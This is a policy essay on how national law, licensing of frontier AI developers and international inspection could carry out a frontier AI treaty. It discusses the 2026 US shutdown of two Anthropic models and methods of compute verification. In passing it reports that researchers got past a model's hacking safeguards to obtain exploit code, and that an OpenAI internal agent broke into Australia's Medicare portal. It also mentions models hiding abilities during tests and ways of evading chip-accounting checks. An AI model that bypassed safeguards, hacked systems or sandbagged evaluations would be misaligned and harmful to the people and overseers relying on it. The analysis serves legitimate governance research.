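The AI Act also comes closest to the sixth part, because it lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement with the EU. A treaty's technical body is not a foreign regulator, so the EU would probably have to widen this rule to include it.

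The company's run would fall far below the threshold in San Francisco. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* calls California's act the first US state statute aimed at frontier model developers.

According to that survey's (2026) summary, SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework, publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. The act defines large developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its computing threshold is 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the level at which the MIRI draft would ban training. A company could carry out a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations without reporting it under SB 53, but the draft treaty would prohibit that run.

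New York and Illinois go further than California in some respects. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers must register with the state and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor who already knows a company's systems could be useful to a treaty body. But none of the three states can refuse permission for a training run.

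California's fines are also small. The maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion a year. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million.

A treaty would bind the United States as a whole, so the federal government would be responsible for every state without such a law. The Council of Europe convention eases this problem by letting a federal government commit only to informing its states about matters under their control and encouraging them to act. A similar clause in a frontier AI treaty would leave a very large gap in its coverage.

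Current US federal law offers little that could put an AI treaty into effect. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), which covers rules up to 15 August 2026, finds that the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 funds and coordinates research but does not set approval rules for models. The government's best-known guide to managing AI risks is voluntary. Bills before Congress would go further.

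A company in Beijing could train a model without telling anyone, because China's 2023 measures on generative AI exempt research that does not provide a service to the public. Launching the model would be harder, because a company must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers a chatbot that could influence public opinion. In practice, registration works much like a licence, since officials can delay it. Regulators can also require the company to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work.

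China therefore has the strongest gatekeeper of the three, but its officials look mainly for political and other forbidden content. A government-backed framework published in 2025 does discuss loss of control over AI and the use of AI to make weapons, but companies don't have to follow it.

All these laws focus on what a company releases or how it manages risk. Under the MIRI draft, governments would have to act earlier, when the company has a plan and data but no model yet.

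### When governments change their laws

The main objection to relying on national laws is that they differ in strength and governments can repeal them. In the United States, for example, President Joe Biden ordered companies in October 2023 to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations to the federal government. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

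A treaty can't stop a government from repealing its own law, but it changes the consequences. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can't use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. If Biden's order had carried out a treaty, Trump could have revoked it, but the United States would still have owed the other parties the same reports. They could have complained, demanded an explanation or stopped sending their own reports, though Trump might have revoked the order anyway.

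The protection also depends on how precise the treaty is. Under the Council of Europe convention, a party can change its declaration about private companies at any time. The EU could repeal the AI Act, switch to "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine has, and remain a party, provided it still did something about the risks. Each party must report on its measures within two years and give an independent body the power to oversee them. The parties meet to review how the convention is working, but they can only make recommendations.

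The MIRI draft sets a much firmer minimum. A country would breach it by letting a company train a model with 10²⁵ operations, even if the country's own law allowed it. Uneven laws might also matter less at first than they do for chemical weapons, because good laws in just the United States and China would cover most of the largest computing clusters.

But fixed numbers go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. Their draft calls for a review conference every three years. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²² by the first conference, well inside the range where companies could still get approval.

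To address this, the draft bans most research into more efficient training and lets the head of the technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency. Such a change expires after 30 days unless the United States and China both agree to keep it.

Few legislatures could amend a statute in 30 days, so national laws would have to let another body update the threshold. The EU's AI Act already allows the European Commission to adjust its threshold. In California, a state agency can only recommend that the legislature make changes.

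American courts might not enforce a threshold set by an international body. The closest precedent is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Scher and colleagues cite it as a success because Congress amended the Clean Air Act to ban ozone-depleting substances that private companies made. But in 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that the parties' later decisions on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide were not law that American courts could enforce. So Congress would probably have to authorise a federal agency to adopt each new AI threshold.

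A government that dislikes the minimum can also leave the treaty. The Council of Europe convention allows this on a little over three months' notice. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, and the departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters before it leaves.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) recommends four months instead. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long, and Finke wants the treaty's members to be able to respond if an outsider starts to catch up. Finke also expects governments to insist on a plausible way to leave, because their views of AI's risks and benefits will probably change faster than their views on most other subjects.

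A long notice period would make national laws more durable. A company that persuaded its government to leave the MIRI treaty would still face a year of limits, so it would have less reason to lobby for withdrawal. The duty to disable chips is less credible. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it goes beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties, and a government angry enough to leave is unlikely to disable its own largest data centres as it withdraws.

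## Licensing frontier AI developers

A licence is official permission that a company must get before it starts an activity, and that a government can refuse or withdraw. Registration, as in New York, only identifies developers to the government, while disclosure and audits, as in California and Illinois, show how they manage risk. A voluntary White House accord also calls for leading companies to hire auditors. None of these measures requires a developer to get permission before releasing a new model.

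An export licence only permits sending an item, or knowledge of it, to foreigners. A company can usually make and sell the same item at home without one. In June 2026 the US government used export licensing to take two of Anthropic's models off the market.

### What a licence adds to a treaty

If nobody may develop frontier AI without a licence, the government has a list of every lawful developer. It can make the treaty's rules conditions of each licence and refuse companies that won't meet them. Licensing also makes enforcement simpler, because prosecutors would only have to prove that a company trained a model without permission, not that the model was dangerous, which is much harder to prove.

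The United States, for example, uses licensing to apply its safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency to nuclear plants. Running a power reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is illegal, and Part 75 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations imposes duties on licence holders to implement that agreement.

If the IAEA chose to inspect Entergy's reactor in Arkansas, the NRC would require Entergy to provide the design information, accounts and access set out in Part 75. If Entergy refused, the NRC could fine it and, as a last resort, suspend or revoke its licence. Entergy can't earn money from a reactor it isn't allowed to run, so it has a strong reason to let the inspectors in.

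### The June 2026 shutdown

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that seemed to rule out licences for AI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to design a voluntary testing scheme. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

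Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for the executive order's clause against licensing. David Sacks, who remained influential in the White House after leaving it, secured a voluntary scheme when others were pressing for a mandatory one.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against being used for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then got round Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

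Rasser writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also develops competing models.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) says his stated reason was that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might get hold of the models.

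Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow way to bypass the safeguards did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. But it also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

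On 26 June Lutnick let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the filter blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. The company also reports that every model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, the shutdown denied attackers very little. But Anthropic was testing a claim against its own product, and the government has not published its evidence.

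The fullest official defence came in July from Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency. He told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said this kind of assessment was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing centre. However, Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable's original and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Kessler did not explain what finding had justified a worldwide restriction.

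Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that besides restricting Anthropic, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, calls the two actions a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". That description seems fair, because Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary process, which puts considerable pressure on them to take part.

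The shutdown worked quickly because users could reach the models only through servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, Lutnick could still have withdrawn permission three days later, but nobody could have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Commerce Department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers. None of those letters had restricted access for all foreigners worldwide.

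It is unclear whether US export law allows the government to require a license for foreign access to a model hosted in the United States. When a user in Toronto queries Anthropic's model on an American server, the weights and code stay on that server. Export rules do treat some transfers inside the United States as exports, such as showing controlled source code to a foreign engineer. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that these rules require a "release" of the technology, and that the Commerce Department said in 2016 that merely potential access was not a release.

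Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access. The bill suggests that the department lacks this power now, though legislators sometimes write a bill only to settle doubt about what existing law covers.

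The government's best argument is about distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. If foreign developers can acquire a model's abilities this way, giving them access starts to look like handing over the technology.

The Harvard Law Review essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. The rules on release to foreigners inside the United States exclude the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though an engineer can slowly work out the source code from it. The comparison is weaker for users abroad, because sending either version out of the country can count as an export. However, a hosted model sends these users only its answers.

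One customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm and asked a judge to cancel the order. Legion relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political importance.

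No judge ruled on any of this. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Spencer Fane, the firm of Legion's lawyers, confirms that Legion dropped the case once access returned. The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) had also asked the department in a letter on 18 June whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute sets for controls on emerging technologies. Kessler later confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said that none was required.

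An export licence would be a poor basis for a treaty even if courts upheld it. Lutnick's order applied to foreigners, so Anthropic could lawfully have kept training the model and selling it to Americans. When he eased the order, American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. The order did not protect other countries from a dangerous model in American hands, which their governments would want a treaty to do.

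### The bills before Congress

By December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for a statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None has become law. OpenAI has published a milder plan of its own.

| Proposal | Does a company need permission? | What else the government could do |
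|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Yes, before release | Block dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | No general licence | Put evaluators inside companies, block dangerous models and limit how fast capabilities grow |
| FRONTIER Act | No | Block dangerous models |
| OpenAI's blueprint | No, but testing before release is compulsory | Recommend changes |

Only the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, is a full licensing law. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Schiff had set out his reasons in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), which argues that Congress let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake.

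The SAFE AI Act is sponsored by Republican Celeste Maloy and Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs. They announced it on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) and later released a discussion draft. The Act's power to limit the growth of capabilities could affect training as well as release. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and METR, a research group that tests AI models, finds that the length of the software tasks these models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would double five times before most of the measures took effect.

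The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Under the July version, private firms called independent verification organisations would check developers' safety claims. According to Sexton (2026) in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. But the Act would not require anyone to decide before each release whether the model was safe enough.

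That emergency power matters because the MONITOR Act doesn't require a licence until a model is released. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was an internal model still in training, so a release licence would have come too late to prevent the breach. The MIRI draft treaty instead requires permission before training.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the same day as Trump's order, would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

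This is a retreat from OpenAI's earlier position. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the company openly advocated licensing around the time of the first global AI safety summit, in 2023. Eight days later, Anthropic went further than OpenAI by proposing a system like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests.

### Objections to licensing

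A common worry is that the largest companies would shape a licence to suit themselves. Anthropic's later conduct somewhat supports this. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a leaked draft bill that the company was showing lawmakers in October. Hashim judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now.

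Rasser replies that the existing system is captured. In June a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary set off a worldwide shutdown, and nobody outside the government checked the evidence. He would give a new agency fixed terms for its leaders, published findings, limits on moving between the agency and industry, and public money instead of fees from companies. These protections are sensible, but the June episode isn't evidence that they would be enough. Even an agency with an independent director may have to rely on Anthropic to explain how the company's model works.

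Licensing could also keep small developers out. In *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, the free-market think tank CEI praises Trump's order for rejecting licences but is uneasy even about officials choosing "trusted partners". Khan's (2026) commentary on OpenAI's plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, compares compulsory audits and tests to a tollbooth that a start-up meets just as it reaches the frontier.

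The usual reply is to exempt all but the biggest companies. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that duties under the FRONTIER Act depend on the developer's size. Khan counts only about five frontier laboratories in any case.

That reply works for a national law with a high threshold, but less well for a strict treaty. The MIRI draft requires approval for training runs above 10²² operations. A start-up with 16 H100 chips, averaging half their top speed on 16-bit numbers, would reach that point in:

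10²² ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 15 days

So a company with half a million dollars' worth of chips would need permission for any training run longer than about two weeks. A licensing office could handle small runs with a short form and a quick answer, but it would have far more than five applicants.

The danger of political abuse is harder to dismiss. Months before the shutdown, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military used its models. Fortune (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked both the label and Trump's instruction that federal agencies stop using Claude. At a hearing on 30 July, she called the government's position "really troubling". Sexton points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities to Fable 5 but received no such order. A company that had quarrelled with the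 government would have good reason to fear a licence that one official could cancel, though none of this proves that Lutnick acted out of spite.

A statute could require written reasons, equal treatment and court review. Rasser suggests a series of increasingly strict responses, from ordering a repair to restricting access, so that officials don't have to choose between doing nothing and shutting a model down. He proposes a 72-hour review for emergencies, then a temporary order, with a full written decision within 30 days.

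Court review may be too slow to help much. Legion sued eleven days after the order, and the shutdown ended a week later, leaving the court nothing to decide. Under Rasser's deadlines, a temporary order could have lasted longer than the 18-day shutdown. The ladder would probably have helped more, because Anthropic could have repaired the filter while Fable 5 stayed online.

### CAISI and the problem of expertise

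Regulators also know less than the companies they regulate, and CAISI has few resources for closing the gap. Rasser puts its staff at roughly 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, around a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. Sexton gives its budget as $15 million. Anthropic says that before releasing Fable 5, it worked with American and British officials and private testers who spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. CAISI has testing agreements with five developers, so it has about six employees for each, including support staff.

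Even so, CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a properly equipped centre would cost about $84 million a year, and Sexton wants at least $100 million. Either sum is small for a government that plans to spend $301 million on enforcing export controls. Lack of money is the easiest part of the problem to fix, though hiring would still be hard because AI companies can pay far more than the civil service.

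Rasser argues that even a 72-hour review is feasible if the agency has tested the model before release. Its staff would then only have to check one new claim against results on file. This is plausible for a flaw like the one Amazon reported, but it would be much harder if the claim was that a model had learned to hide its abilities during tests.

Private verifiers could add staff quickly, but the developers would pay them, and Sexton warns that they might become rubber stamps. ARI wants the government to do the checking first because the market for private verifiers does not yet exist. Khan also thinks government testing could be faster and more independent while there are so few frontier companies.

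The effect of a staff shortage depends on what happens when the regulator is late. OpenAI's plan lets a company go ahead if its evaluation is late, so Congress could weaken the rule just by cutting CAISI's budget. If a licence were required, the model would stay off the market until CAISI decided, and companies would lobby either to expand CAISI or to have it approve models without reviewing them.

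### Whether other states could trust the licence

Suppose the United States and China each promised to license only models that had passed an agreed test. China would know from an American licence that an official had approved the model, but not whether the official had tested it properly. The main test under Trump's order is classified. Lutnick's letters were private, and other governments learned what was in them from the press. Americans would find it no easier to judge China's registration system for chatbots.

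Both governments would also have reasons to be lenient. They want their own companies to win, and their armed forces buy the models. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic began because the company wanted more limits on military use than the Pentagon did. A treaty would require that same government to refuse a licence for a model its generals wanted.

Rasser proposes that allies recognise one another's security reviews, starting with a network of ten governments that already work together on testing. That could spare companies from repeating tests in each country. The proposal relies on trust, which the United States and China don't have in each other. Certifying a whole country's system would also still require someone to check its licensing office.

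A licence from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission obliges a plant operator such as Entergy to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The inspectors take their own measurements to check that all the plant's plutonium is there, rather than accepting the licence as proof. An AI licence could likewise oblige a company to admit foreign inspectors, but they would need something they could measure for themselves.

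## Inspecting an AI company under a treaty

Inspectors at an AI company would have to check both that the company obeys its government and that the government is not helping the company cheat. A national regulator can check the company, but other countries have little reason to trust what the regulator says about its own government.

In his 2025 talk, Scher imagined China saying it had told its citizens to turn in their AI chips. The United States would not know whether they had done so. A Chinese company might have hidden chips from the authorities, or the authorities might have let it keep them. A government can send the police into a company that has deceived it, but a government that is part of the deception will try to keep inspectors away.

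Domestic audits cover only the company being audited. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that California's SB 53 leaves companies to design their own precautions but lets government bodies check their claims. An honest Californian audit could show that OpenAI follows its safety framework, but China could not learn from it whether the Pentagon was training a model elsewhere.

Even governments' own checks on AI companies are weak at present. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) looks at the EU's AI Act, President Biden's revoked reporting order and Britain's voluntary testing. All three relied on companies' own figures for the computing they used, and none had an independent technical way to confirm those figures.

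International searches are one way to check the government as well as the company. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants. This would guard against both lax self-policing and foreign overreach. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would let unusual patterns in computing data trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government would have to accuse another. States rarely make such accusations when the suspect has a powerful ally.

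### What inspectors would need to see

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the task into four claims that inspectors would have to confirm:

1. The company trained and ran its models in the way it says it did.
2. The models, and the code and data behind them, meet the treaty's rules.
3. The company's records account for all the computing at its known data centres.
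4. Nobody has a hidden data centre or a large undeclared collection of chips.

Inspectors can do most of this work on the company's premises. But to rule out hidden data centres, they would have to search a whole country with its government's help.

At a known data centre, inspectors would count the chips, install cameras to make sure that none leave, and compare the company's logs with what the chips could have done. The method resembles nuclear material accounting:

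unexplained computing = computing the chips could have done − computing the records explain

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100 chips that average half their top speed on 16-bit numbers. In 30 days they would perform:

10,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5 × 2.59 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations

The MIRI draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is about 8% of the month's computing. Inspectors would therefore have to account for more than 92% of that computing to rule out a banned run, and their estimate of the chips' average speed would have a margin of error. Baker and colleagues concentrate on much larger projects, which use thousands of chips for several months, partly because small violations are hard to distinguish from statistical noise.

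Inspectors would also need the code, data and logs for each large training run. They could repeat a sample of the steps on other chips and see whether the results matched the company's records. This takes much less computing than repeating the whole run.

Monitoring staff matters most if the treaty restricts research, because testing a new idea usually takes far fewer chips than training a frontier model. Scher estimates that roughly tens of thousands of people do work relevant to frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview the most important ones. Auditors could also work full-time inside the leading companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. OpenAI could keep selling its existing models while the auditors checked that it wasn't developing better ones.

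Interviews will reveal less as AI systems take over more of the research. Inspectors would then have to monitor what the models were working on. That might be technically harder, but it would raise fewer legal objections than monitoring employees.

The company would have its own secrets to protect. A rival with a copy of the model's weights could use the model without paying to train it, and could learn from the training code how to build the next one. The logs may contain customers' private conversations. Managed access would protect the company less well than it protects a chemical plant, because inspectors need to check the weights and code themselves.

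An automated reviewer could read the company's code and report only whether the company broke a rule. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes secure areas inside chips that run only software both sides have approved. Inspectors could test a model there without seeing its weights, although existing chips may not be secure enough to keep out a determined government.

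### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues describe six independent layers of checks. Three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. The other three use security features built into chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The methods that rely on people are the most ready, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to hide something.

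Ansari rates 20 hardware methods and finds that those a treaty needs most are the least developed. This table combines the ratings of Ansari, Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart:

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Site visits, chip counts and cameras | Whether declared chips are still there | Usable now, if inspectors can get in |
| Cloud billing and power records | Roughly how much a data centre is doing | Usable now |
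| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | False records or secret projects | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| Repeating part of a training run | Whether the company's records are true | Needs research and a computing cluster that both sides trust |
| Recording data traffic between chips | Whether the chips did only what the company declared | Needs research |
| Counters built into chips | How many operations each chip performed | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 more to spread widely |

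Some of the technology already exists in a weaker form. Nvidia's H100 has counters that track its operations, but the company designed them for debugging, not for proving anything to a foreign government. Researchers have also trained software to recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to fool it.

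*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster even if the two sides don't trust the same processor. The recording would give inspectors evidence, but they would still have to work out whether the computing broke the rules.

Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. An inspector who can walk through a data centre has less need for a chip that reports its own location. So companies and governments that want to keep inspectors outside will probably have to wait years for the tools to do without them.

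Finding undeclared chips is the weakest part of the system. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that they focus more on monitoring known sites than on this problem. It cites research by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them but located the buildings that house only 15% of the total.

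The chips missing from Epoch AI's count aren't necessarily hidden. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large facilities, whereas a government could demand sales records. Tracking new chips should be easier because so few factories can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today, but their paper covers only technical feasibility, not law or politics.

None of these methods directly measures how dangerous a model is, and there is still no reliable test for that. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with the INF Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off.

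### Searches of private premises in the United States

A treaty can't override the US Constitution, so the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches would apply to AI companies as they do to chemical plants. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that safety inspectors needed a warrant to enter an electrical and plumbing business whose owner had turned them away. But they could get one without evidence that the business had broken the law if they showed that they had chosen it under a neutral plan.

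The Justice Department's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996) used this reasoning to defend routine inspections of chemical plants. It added that chemical companies could expect less privacy because environmental laws already regulated them heavily. AI companies have no such history of regulation. In 2015 the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four industries as closely regulated enough to lose most of their privacy: liquor, guns, mining and car junkyards.

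Needing a warrant probably wouldn't prevent routine inspections of AI companies. Congress could require companies to declare large data centres and set neutral rules for choosing which to inspect, and a judge could then issue the kind of warrant described in *Barlow's*.

Undeclared sites are harder to inspect than declared ones. Under the chemical weapons statute (OpenJurist, *22 USC 6725*), a challenge inspection that the owner refuses needs a criminal warrant. If an AI treaty copied this rule, the evidence for the warrant might come from a foreign intelligence agency that didn't want to show it to an American judge.

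The Justice Department argued that the United States would still be complying with the Chemical Weapons Convention if a judge refused a warrant for an inspection. If a judge did so under an AI treaty, China might accept the same legal argument but still want to know what was in the building.

Two other features of the chemical weapons law would cause problems in an AI treaty. The bill that the Justice Department defended kept inspectors away from research and personnel data as far as the convention allowed. Chemical inspectors can do their job without these records, but AI inspectors may need them more than any others. American law also lets the president reject an inspector who would threaten the country's security or "economic well-being", and according to the text on GovInfo, no court can review that decision. A president could use a similar clause to reject every Chinese expert with enough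 knowledge to inspect effectively.

### Trade secrets and free speech

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and trade secrets can count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government might owe Monsanto compensation for disclosing pesticide data it had promised to keep secret. Monsanto had no such claim over data it submitted after Congress changed the rules and warned that disclosure was possible. Congress could therefore reduce the risk of owing compensation by telling AI companies in advance what inspectors would see and who else might receive it. Congress would also need to create new penalties for leaks, because the main federal law against leaking trade secrets covers US government employees but not foreign inspectors.

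A ban on AI research would have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train models, because engineers write and discuss them as text, but probably doesn't protect weights, which are instructions to a machine. They rely partly on *Bernstein v. United States*, in which a mathematician challenged export rules that stopped him from publishing an encryption program. Courts sided with him, but the case never reached the Supreme Court and set no binding precedent.

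The government would have the most difficulty defending rules that made AI research secret. Courts treat a ban on publication as a "prior restraint" and presume it unconstitutional. To overcome that presumption, the government must show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. The closest precedent is from 1979, when a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Another newspaper then published similar material, and the government dropped the case before a higher court could rule. Mark and Scher doubt that speculative risks from AI would meet the same standard. An incident like the Medicare breach, which did little damage, probably wouldn't meet it either.

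A requirement to get approval before releasing a model has a better chance. According to Mark and Scher, the law should set clear standards, require prompt decisions, allow appeals to a court, and make the government justify any refusal. Congress would have to give an agency this power explicitly. It should also exempt the agency from some ordinary procedures, since White House review of a rule can take up to 90 days before public comment and another 90 afterwards.

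Limits on chips are the safest legally, because the First Amendment doesn't cover hardware. Chips are also what inspectors can measure best. A treaty that concentrated on chips would avoid much of the litigation, but it would do less to stop companies from finding ways to train better models with the chips they were allowed to keep.

### Europe and China

European law also protects business premises and trade secrets, but international inspectors are more familiar there. If a nuclear operator refuses to admit inspectors from Euratom, the European Commission can ask the EU's Court of Justice for an order.

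The EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate models, but the Commission depends on companies to report incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI didn't report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of code for programmers. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the Medicare breach. LawAI thinks unclear rules may be partly to blame.

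The Chinese government would have little trouble getting inspectors into a private company if it wanted to. OPCW inspectors already visit Chinese chemical plants. But the Data Security Law of 2021 bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. A 2017 law also requires organisations to support the country's intelligence work, so a Chinese company's assurance that its government was complying with the treaty would be very weak evidence.

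### The inspector pay gap

Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An AI inspector who can understand a frontier company's training code could probably get a job there, while chemical weapons inspectors have fewer well-paid alternatives. The OPCW also limits most inspectors to seven years, so it regularly loses its most experienced people.

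A hundred inspectors, about as many as the OPCW has, would cost $100 million a year at $1 million each, or 0.02% of the planned cost of Stargate, the data centre venture. Finding that money would be easier than persuading governments to pay international officials several times what their own ministers earn, or stopping inspectors from taking jobs with companies they had just inspected.

Technicians without top engineering skills can count chips and check cameras, and a smaller group of specialists could examine training runs. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months, so the specialists would need frequent retraining.

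### If governments owned the laboratories

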